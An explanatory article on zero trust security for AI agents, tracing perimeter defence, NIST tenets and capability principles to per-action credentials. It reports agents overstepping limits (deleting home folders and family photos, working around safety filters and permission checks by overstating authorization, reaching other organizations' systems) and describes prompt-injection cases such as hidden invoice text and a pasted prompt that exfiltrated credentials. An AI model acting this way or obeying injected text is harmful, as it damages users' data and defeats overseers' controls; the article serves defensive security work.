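# Zero trust for AI agents: treating third-party model software as untrusted by default

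## What is zero trust, and what did it replace?

Zero trust is the computer security principle that no user, device or program should get access to anything merely because of where it sits on a network, who owns it or who made it. Each request for access has to pass a check, and a request that passes gets only what the task needs. Security specialists developed the idea for office networks in the 2000s and 2010s to replace perimeter security, the practice of guarding a network's boundary and trusting whatever is inside it. Companies have since begun to apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) is one guide to doing this.

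An agent on a laptop poses the same kind of problem as an office network behind a firewall, because third-party software is already running inside the protected system with permissions that nobody decided to give it.

### The guarded boundary

An accounting firm with sixty employees in one building might keep their computers, a file server and a payroll database on one internal network. The network's only line to the internet runs through a firewall, a device that blocks connections from outside unless a rule permits them. An employee in the office can open the file server because it accepts connections from any machine on the internal network. An employee at home uses a VPN, an encrypted link that puts his laptop on the internal network as if he were in the building.

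*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), a paper about Google's own network, compares this arrangement to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Anyone who gets through the gate can move freely inside. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) takes its title from a saying in the security industry that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft in the middle.

Suppose the firm's receptionist opens an infected attachment. The attacker now controls one unimportant computer, but it is inside the network, so the file server and the payroll database accept its connections. The attacker can move from machine to machine until they find something worth stealing. Specialists call this lateral movement, and *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts it among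 the biggest challenges for federal agencies. The firewall is of little use here because it sits at the edge of the network, and traffic between two machines in the building never crosses that edge.

Some attackers do not have to break in. Kindervag's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, a job that gave him the passwords of their clients. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up let his partners keep downloading reports automatically until 2002. The bureaus never noticed. A customer, Ford Motor Credit, found the scheme when it investigated its bills and complaints from victims. The US government estimated that the ring stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. Kindervag classes this as a case of a malicious insider, but it is at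 least as much a case of access that kept working long after anyone had a reason to have it.

The perimeter model also became harder to apply as organizations lost a clear perimeter. If half of the accounting firm works from home, and its email and payroll are with two different cloud providers, it is hard to say what the firewall should surround. Rose and colleagues write that a typical large organization no longer has a single, easily identified boundary.

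The sources weigh these two failures differently. Ward and Beyer accept that perimeter security works well enough as long as everyone works in the company's own buildings. Kindervag would disagree, because a bribed employee is a danger in any building. His objection is the one that applies to AI agents, because an agent starts out inside the perimeter.

### How the idea developed

The first organized challenge to perimeter security came from the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals from large corporations that began publicizing the perimeter's problems in 2004. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a scholarly history of the group, write that firewalls had become hard to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety, and that the interior of the network was vulnerable. The forum called its alternative "de-perimeterisation". Its *Visioning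 White Paper* (2005) set out the aim of influencing technical standards so that organizations could work together safely over open networks. A conference paper of the same year, *The Jericho Forum* (2005), sketched an approach in which every system would have to be able to protect itself against attacks from the network instead of relying on a firewall, while a shared service determined who may do what.

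In October 2013 Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the standards body The Open Group, announced that the Jericho Forum had accomplished its mission and would close. The claim was premature. A year later Ward and Beyer observed that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce perimeter security. The forum had won the argument against relying on the perimeter, but most companies had not yet rebuilt their networks.

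The name "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In a 2010 report, he pointed out that almost every firewall came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", which built the mistake of trusting one side into the hardware. He proposed treating both sides as untrusted. He called for secure access to every resource regardless of location, strict enforcement of least privilege (each user gets only the access the job requires), and inspection and logging of all traffic. He also criticized the industry's favorite motto, "trust but verify". In his experience, security staff trusted a lot and verified very little, so he changed it to "verify and never trust".

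Google's BeyondCorp project was the first large example of zero trust in practice. It removed the privileged internal network and put Google's internal applications on the public internet, behind a checkpoint that decides whether to allow access based on the user and the device. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explain in a follow-up paper, *BeyondCorp*, that the company trusts its internal network no more than any outside one. An engineer in the office goes through the same checks as one in a coffee shop. Google made the change slowly, first running software on employees' machines that only recorded which traffic the new rules would have blocked. It then turned on blocking for people whose traffic had been more than 99.99 percent acceptable under those rules for thirty days, and it let them switch back if something broke.

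In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025), who now works for the security vendor Illumio, argues that zero trust is a strategy for containing attacks and limiting their damage, not a product. He also objects to reducing it to identity checks. He sees segmentation as its foundation, which means dividing a system so that whoever gets into one part cannot reach the rest. BeyondCorp relies heavily on identity, and this difference matters for agents because an agent running under its user's account passes every identity check.

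### NIST's definition and its tenets

The 2020 NIST guideline is the document that most later work cites. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" while assuming that an attacker is already on the network. They then give seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
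2. All communication gets the same protection, wherever it comes from. A request from inside the building earns no credit for being there.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest rights that will do the job. Getting into one resource does not open another.
4. The decision depends on circumstances, such as the user's identity, the condition of the device, the time of day and any unusual behavior.
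5. The organization monitors the condition of all devices, its own included, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Checks come before access and recur while the access lasts.
7. The organization gathers as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its rules.

Rose and colleagues present the guideline's tenets as an ideal and expect most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defenses. The wording also leaves some leeway in how often access is checked. The definition refers to decisions per request, while the third tenet refers to sessions and allows that a check made "sometime recently" may be good enough.

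### One request, from laptop to server

Zero trust needs a place to decide whether to allow a request and a place to enforce that decision. Rose and colleagues call these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Ward and Beyer describe a request that passes through both, in which a Google engineer in a coffee shop wants to open the company's code-review site, which only engineers may use.

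Her browser's request goes to the enforcement point, a proxy server that all traffic to the application must pass through. Her laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a particular machine in Google's inventory. The proxy has no record of who she is yet, so it redirects her to a sign-on page, where she enters her password and a second proof of identity. Her browser returns with a short-lived token, so the proxy now has evidence of both the device and the person.

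The decision point, a component called the Access Control Engine, then checks whether she is in the engineering group, whether the laptop is a company-managed machine in good standing, and whether she and the laptop each have a high enough trust level. A laptop that lacks recent updates may drop to a lower level. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request on to the application. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the request. The engine repeats all the checks for every new request she makes.

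NIST's version divides the work further, with one component deciding whether to allow a connection and a second opening or closing it. In an example from Rose and colleagues, an employee's laptop connects to a human resources database, and the connection closes when the work is finished, the session times out, or a security alert comes in.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain what such a checkpoint cannot do. After screening, passengers mix with crew and staff in the departure area, where everyone is trusted to the level of the last check. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond the point where it stands, so the only way to tighten control is to shrink the zone by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

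Google's checks end once the code is on the engineer's laptop. After that, every program she starts is treated like a passenger who has already cleared airport security.

The NIST guideline mentions isolating programs on a device, but its aim is to protect a vetted application from a laptop that may be infected. It describes running approved applications in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the software inside it can reach or what can reach that software. With a third-party agent, the laptop needs protection from the application instead. A body of work much older than the phrase "zero trust" is the better guide for that.

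### Older principles for programs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) surveys how a computer with many users can keep them out of one another's data. Its glossary includes the problem of third-party software under the term "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. The paper also lists eight design principles that are still taught. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university security course, reproduces the page that lists them. Three of the eight apply directly to agents.

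*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should operate with only the rights needed to do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, and do not mention attackers at that point. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate if something goes wrong.

*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during startup, maintenance and recovery. The paper cautions against checking once and remembering the answer, because the answer will be wrong if the rights change later. NIST's phrase "sometime recently" permits this shortcut.

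*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule allows it. The argument for it is that people notice mistakes sooner. If an administrator lists what a program may open and forgets an item, the program fails, its user complains, and the administrator fixes the list the same afternoon. If the list instead covers what the program may not open, the program still works when an item is missing, and nobody finds out until somebody abuses the gap.

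Ordinary desktop computers have never followed these principles well. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates this with the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a file. On the mainstream systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's rights, so it could search her email for information to sell without breaking any of the operating system's rules. Microsoft writes on its developer blog that in Windows, users have privileges and applications do not, so a program can do anything that the user running it can do.

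*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. On a Unix system, for example, a program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

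Programs could run with less access, and Miller and Shapiro show how with two commands that each copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. Because the user could have named any of her files, the program needs access to all of them. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files itself and passes the open files to `cat`. By convention, `cat` still runs with all of the user's rights, but it needs access only to those two files.

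So a program has more authority than it needs partly because of how people choose to hand work over to it. That choice hardly matters for a copying program, because its behavior is fixed and its users know what it will do.

### An agent tidies a folder

Nobody knows in advance which files an AI agent will open. For example, a user with four hundred files in her Downloads folder might type "tidy this folder" into an agent she has installed.

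The language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot touch the user's disk itself. The harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A tool is an operation the harness can perform for the model, such as listing a folder, reading a file, moving a file or running a command. The harness sends the model the user's request along with descriptions of the tools. The model replies with a request to list the folder, and the harness sends back four hundred names. One of them is `scan0017.pdf`, which could be anything, so the model requests its contents and receives the text of an invoice. The model then requests a new folder called Invoices and has the file moved there. The loop continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps, until the model produces a message that the job is done. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, as it often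 does, the text of every file the agent has read has also been sent to those servers.

The user chose the goal, the model chose the steps, and the harness carried them out with her ambient authority. The task required access to one folder, but the agent could also reach her tax returns, photographs, saved browser passwords and the keys to her employer's servers. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) makes the same observation about agents on scientific supercomputers: an agent launched under valid credentials inherits its user's authority across files, tools and network connections.

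It could go wrong without anyone intending harm. The model may mistake two drafts of a file for duplicates and have the wrong one deleted. An attacker could also hide an instruction in one of the downloaded invoices, in white text on a white background, to find saved passwords and upload them to a certain address. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent reads instructions planted in text and follows them as if its user had given them. It can work because the invoice and the user's request both reach the model as text, and language models, as Li and colleagues explain, do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile content embedded in data.

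In older security research, Miller and colleagues use the term "confused deputy" for a program that acts on behalf of several parties and is manipulated by one of them into misusing its authority. A conventional program becomes a confused deputy through a particular gap in its design, but an agent can become one through its normal work, which includes reading free text from strangers.

An agent's blast radius is the most harm it could do with the access it has. The agent above could delete, alter or send away anything the user could. If the same agent runs in a sandbox where it can reach only the Downloads folder and can connect to nothing on the internet except its model, the worst it can do is lose or expose what is in that folder, as long as the sandbox holds. The model is no more reliable, and the white text may still fool it, but the agent can do much less damage.

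### What "untrusted" means

In security, calling a program "untrusted" means only that nobody is relying on it to behave correctly. The term is not an accusation against the developer, though vendors sometimes take it as one. A company that follows NIST's tenets treats even its own laptops as untrusted, and may block one from the payroll database just because it is missing last month's updates.

Li and colleagues write that the core problem with agents is that they are "too trustworthy". An agent faithfully carries out the instructions it receives, including those an attacker has hidden in the data. Honest developers and a well-meaning model are therefore not enough to stop an attack like the white text in the invoice. Miller and Shapiro similarly object that Solitaire could read its users' email, though they never claim that it does, and that users could only hope it would not.

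## Why treat an agent from a known company as untrusted?

An established company is unlikely to ship an agent that steals its customers' passwords, and it can afford security testing that a lone developer cannot. But it controls only part of what its agent does on a given laptop. The rest depends on what the user types, which steps the model happens to choose, what strangers have written in the files and web pages the agent reads, and what other developers have put into its add-ons.

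*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering article about its own agents, sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehavior and outside attacks. Compromised add-ons are an unusual route for an outside attack because users install them on purpose.

### Careless and malicious users

Anthropic's examples of misuse include users who have the agent bypass an annoying check, users who have it run a destructive command they don't understand, and users who mean harm. In a company, the files at risk often belong to someone other than the user. For example, an employee on her last day could have an agent copy the client list.

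Vendors train their models to refuse harmful requests, with partial success. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a test of 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware or covert surveillance software. Anthropic ran each request ten times in Claude Code, its coding agent. The model refused 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The test left out some safeguards that Anthropic may add in its products, so harmful requests probably succeed less often in real use.

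A model cannot refuse every malicious request without also refusing some legitimate ones. A network's administrator and an attacker can use identical words to ask a model to probe the network for weak points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example of this trade-off. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often.

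### Deleted files

Agents rarely refuse careless requests, because a request like "clean up this old repository" is reasonable. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, has collected users' reports of how such requests went wrong.

In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a command that started deleting files from the root of his file system, the folder that contains all others. The operating system blocked the deletion of its own files, which his account did not own, but the command deleted every file he did own. Wolak had left on the approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action, but according to Docker, Claude Code failed to detect how much the command would delete.

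According to a November 2025 report, Claude Code mistakenly named a folder `~`, which is the command shell's shorthand for the user's home folder. When the agent later tried to delete the misnamed folder, the command ran on the home folder instead.

In December a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home folder. The user lost documents, family photos and saved passwords, and could not recover them because the drive had already cleared the freed space.

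Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026. Shortly afterward, the investor Nick Davidov used it to organize his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to touch only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, with commands that bypassed the Trash. Davidov recovered the photos because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

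These accounts come from the users themselves, and Docker repeats them to sell a remedy. Anthropic did tag Wolak's report as a bug and a security matter. We can't tell from these cases how often agents delete the wrong thing, because nobody counts the cleanups that go well.

Docker claims that its sandbox contains this entire class of failure. That seems right for the three deletions by Claude Code, because the home folder would have been out of reach. I don't think it applies to Davidov's photos. Cowork already ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders a user has shared with it, so the photos were presumably in a folder he had shared. Docker says a lost workspace can be rebuilt from the stored copy of the code, but that would not recover the photos.

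### Overreach by the model

The deletions look like mistakes. A model can also overreach, taking a step that serves the task but that nobody authorized. Anthropic's engineers write that stronger models misread situations less often and make fewer mistakes, but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

A vendor cannot easily rule out unwanted behavior, because it trains the model by rewarding success on practice tasks rather than writing its behavior line by line. A flawed task can reward the wrong thing. During the training of Fable 5.1, some practice environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and the habit spread to other environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

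Anthropic then monitored its own staff's use of the finished model and found cases where it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the monitored outputs, and the workarounds were directed at finishing the user's task. But an agent can produce hundreds of outputs in one job. If a job takes 200 outputs and the cases are spread evenly, at most about 2 percent of jobs would include one.

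A company's good reputation is weak evidence about agent behavior that the company itself has not yet seen. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had gained access to other organizations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In OpenAI's case, the organization was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic found its own three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review old evaluation records, so the public record of its agents had not included them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges that its internal tests had not caught recent cases of this kind.

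OpenAI has also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that it observed in its models over six months. The programmer Simon Willison highlights one about the summaries that agents write, and continue from, when a conversation grows too long. OpenAI caught some models in training writing instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later work, which was in effect prompt injection without an attacker.

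### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a mishap at a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could use its compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The operators let the compiler write to a system folder so it could keep usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

The compiler also let customers name a file for its debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the customer had no right to change. The operating system had no information about whose request the compiler was carrying out. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and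 could not indicate which one it was using.

An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads something its user did not write. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives the example of an agent summarizing an inbox that reads an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The attacker does not need to pick a victim because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

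Hardy's problem can be solved by having the customer hand over an open file instead of its name, as in the `cat` command. The compiler can then write only where the customer could. Database programmers found a similar solution when text typed into web forms kept running as database commands. They sent the command and the text separately.

Language models have no equivalent. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan explain that a model processes a sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and has no mechanism for marking which tokens carry authority. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train the model to rank some instructions above others, but attackers can include the same markers or claim the higher rank. No fix so far is complete for this reason, but fixes can still be useful, and attacks now succeed much less often than they did in 2025.

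### The pasted prompt

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when the attacker's instructions come from the user. The researcher emailed an employee a friendly request to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in. The agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

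Defenses inside the model are designed to detect a gap between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. For example, an instruction to forward a month of messages stands out when the user asked only for a summary. Here, sending the credentials was part of the user's request, so Anthropic concludes that the model's defenses had nothing unusual to catch. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

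The remark about the contractor is debatable, because a careful one might have asked why a setup script sends passwords to an unfamiliar address. That contractor would be objecting to the action itself, no matter who requested it, so the check does not depend on knowing the user's intent. Limits on the agent's environment don't depend on it either. If the agent cannot open the credentials file, or cannot connect to the outside address, the prompt fails for everyone who pastes it. Anthropic names these two limits as the only defense that holds in this situation.

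After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive marker to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

Later models have not closed this gap. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, but Anthropic also found it more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), an article on a small technology site, identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends marking pasted text as such. That should help when a user pastes a document and asks a question about it, but it would help less in the February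 exercise, where the pasted text was the request.

### Updates, add-ons and model files

An agent's update runs with the same rights as the agent, so an attacker who gets into a vendor's release process reaches every customer at once. In July 2025, an attacker slipped a prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for a popular code editor, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Customers had installed a genuine update from a reputable vendor, and Amazon reported that the code failed to run because the attacker had made a syntax error.

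Most agents also accept tools from other developers. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called an MCP server gives the agent access to a resource such as a code repository, a browser or a database. The harness shows the model a description of each tool, so an attacker can hide instructions in the description as well as in the tool's code. Agents can also use add-ons called skills, which are files of instructions for doing a certain kind of job.

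Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) gives a rough idea of the exposure. About half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed, and 1 in 7 of those, or about 7 percent of all developers, had at least one security finding. Snyk confirmed 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions and 98 malicious code patterns in skill files. In a separate study of 3,984 public skills, it found a critical security problem in 13.4 percent.

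Snyk sells tools for finding such problems, and its sample included early users of one of its own products, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. A finding also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Still, Snyk's reviewers confirmed that some of the public skills were built to steal credentials or install backdoors, and choosing one agent vendor over another would not prevent that.

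Checking an add-on before installing it gives only limited protection. Anthropic's engineers point out that a user can read the code of a tool on her own machine and keep that version, while the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after she has approved it. Even a tool that passes every malware check can deliver hostile text. For example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub may load a project description in which an attacker has planted instructions.

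Some downloaded model files can run an attacker's code when they are loaded. This risk is easy to miss because a model is mostly a long list of numbers and does not look like a program. For years, the usual way to save a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, relied on a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and a step can call any function by name with any input. An attacker can add a step that runs system commands as soon as someone loads the file, with that person's permissions and before the model produces any output.

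Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file does not run code from it. PyTorch has also restricted by default what its loader will execute. Neither change affects how the model behaves once it is loaded. Whoever trained it could have taught it to act normally until a certain phrase appears, and a safe file format would not remove that behavior.

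### How often prompt injection succeeds

The published rates depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1 percent per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 put the attack success rate at roughly 0.1 percent for one attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. If attempts were independent, a 0.1 percent rate would give 9.5 percent after 100. The measured rate is lower partly because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. Rounding matters too, since a true rate of 0.05 percent would give about 5 percent. The dependence between attempts is obvious for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus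 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt, which would imply 99 percent after 100 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 63 percent.

| Model | Gray Swan test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | – | – | 5–6% |
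| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

All four rows come from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan, but the attacks differ, so results from different tests are only loosely comparable. On the September benchmark, the best model from another company had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

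A rate also depends on the set of attacks used to measure it. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8 percent for the same model. Anthropic had since added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed part of the test setup.

The Fable 5.1 card includes a much harsher test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 57 percent of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, 13 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one still succeeded in 36 scenarios.

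Anthropic considers this test easier for the attacker than real life, because real attackers do not know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt. That is reasonable, though an attacker can subscribe to the same agent and practice attacks on it privately.

When a request to Fable 5.1 trips a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64 percent of the requests in the harsh test. Every successful attack was against the older model, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. A user who picks an agent because its model scored well may therefore have a weaker model doing part of the work.

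Anthropic's products appear so often in this evidence partly because Anthropic publishes more of it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared the safety documents for the main vendors' models after May 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. If a vendor publishes no rate, its customers cannot tell whether its agent is better or worse than the others.

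### Do better models need less distrust?

Some evidence supports relaxing restrictions on these agents. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given. In tests of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, or against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with all of Anthropic's safeguards on. Companies give an experienced accountant more access than a trainee, and a good record should count for something with software too.

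If an agent's access stays the same, a better model makes it safer, and its user can reasonably supervise it less. But zero successful attacks in 129 test scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The scenarios were not a random sample, and attackers will look for whatever the test left out.

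The comparison with the accountant also fails when the vendor releases a new model. An accountant's record is about one person, but an update can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the product keeps its name. The new model may be worse in some respects. In the test with the harsher attacker, 91 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and only 19 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same generation. Every copy of a model also has the same blind spot, so it can affect many firms at once, whereas an accountant's affects only one.

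The biggest difficulty is that owners give agents more access as the agents become more reliable. Expected harm is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose an agent fails in 1 percent of its jobs and each failure costs $1,000, for an expected loss of $10 per job. If a better model fails in only 0.1 percent of jobs, but its owner now lets it work on systems where a failure costs $100,000, the expected loss rises tenfold to $100 per job.

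Anthropic's engineers say that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. They think the benefits justify it as long as something limits the potential damage. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great.

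## How does checking each action differ from guarding a perimeter?

A company can limit the damage an agent might do by guarding the boundary of the system it works in, or by checking each action it attempts there. These checks happen at or near the system the action would affect, not only at the boundary.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, has an example that helps compare the two approaches. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, code that interprets structured text. The parser is in a private repository, where the company keeps a program's files and their history. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for others to review. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production. But the repository contains instructions to install a dependency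 (a package of outside code) that the company has not approved and to disable a security test. Suppose the agent obeys.

### The parser bug under each rule

Under perimeter security, the developer signs in to the company network and starts the agent on her laptop, where it runs under her account. It reads the parser's code, as she could. It then downloads the unapproved package from a public site. This is the only step that crosses the firewall, which allows it because the company's developers routinely download packages. The agent disables the security test by editing a file in the repository, where she may edit any file. If her account can also merge changes into the official code, the agent can merge this one. Every system has correctly confirmed that the request comes from a developer on the company network.

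Checking each action requires more information than guarding a perimeter. According to OpenAI's guide, a request should establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose, within what limits, and how another system can verify all of this. The guide does not answer these questions for the parser bug, but its rules for credentials imply roughly these answers.

When the developer submits her request, the company's system creates a task and gives the agent a token, a signed piece of data that ties the task to her and to this running copy of the agent. The agent then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each of which allows only certain actions on one resource. For example, one credential might let the agent read this repository and propose changes to it for the next hour.

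| What the agent tries | Does it succeed under a perimeter rule? | Does it succeed under per-action checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the parser's code | Yes, her account can read it | Yes, the credential covers reading this repository |
| Install the unapproved package | Yes, the firewall permits package downloads | No, the package is not on the company's approved list |
| Disable the security test | Yes, her account can edit the file | Only in the agent's own copy, because the repository blocks the change |
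| Open a draft pull request | Yes | Yes, the task includes it |
| Merge the change | Yes, if her account can merge | No, the credential does not cover merging |

None of these refusals depends on detecting the attack. If the fix needs a new package, OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and request a new decision, so that its access never expands unnoticed.

OpenAI concedes that the agent may still waste time or write something harmful into the parser. Any harmful change would stay in a draft until somebody reviewed it.

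### An identity for the agent

The repository can apply these limits only if it can distinguish the agent from the developer. The developer is allowed to merge changes and the agent is not, so an agent that uses her password can bypass the limits. OpenAI therefore recommends giving agents identities separate from employees' identities. In its guide, an agent's identity combines several pieces of evidence: an inventory of the agent's software, the identity of the specific running copy, the task, and often the session.

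A credential can identify its holder precisely and still permit far too much. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an experiment on agents' credentials, compares several kinds of token. The broad token has a valid signature and an expiry time, and it names the agent, the task and the intended service, but it doesn't limit actions or resources. The scoped token adds a list of permitted actions and resources, and the service checks each request against that list before carrying it out. The model cannot write or extend the list. A stricter version also requires the agent to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. That version passed all eight checks the researchers had set in advance, including tests with a stolen token and a replayed request.

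Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential can be used. Unlike the passwords in the Cummings case, a credential that expires within the hour is useless the next day, but an attacker who takes over the agent mid-task can still use it. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps. A token that the agent has already obtained may remain valid after the agent stops, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

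The vendors have not settled whose identity an agent should use. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a spectrum at the company. At one end, an agent with a single job, such as sorting support tickets, uses an account that belongs to no person. At the other, an agent on an employee's laptop uses the employee's credentials, and the employee answers for the result. Clinton is wary of the middle, where an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching, because accountability becomes unclear.

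OpenAI's design is close to that middle ground and relies on records that connect each action to the task and to the person who started it. Anthropic's engineers chose a compromise for Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, which administrators can revoke without affecting the user's access. More broadly, Anthropic expects a blend of agents having their own identities and inheriting their users'.

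Standards are at an early stage too. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post from late October, was only the second in a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. OpenAI cites an internet standard on the subject that is still a draft.

### Least agency

According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the security nonprofit OWASP added the principle of least agency as a companion to least privilege in its list of the top ten risks for agents, released on December 9, 2025. Aikido, a security company, summarizes least agency as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. In its zero trust guide, Anthropic applies the principle to what each tool can do, how often, and where. For example, a database tool might allow only read queries, and an email summarizer would be unable to send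 or delete messages.

Least privilege may not be enough, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send email. The agent may need both permissions for its job, but a prompt injection or an odd chain of reasoning could lead it to combine them and email customer records to a stranger.

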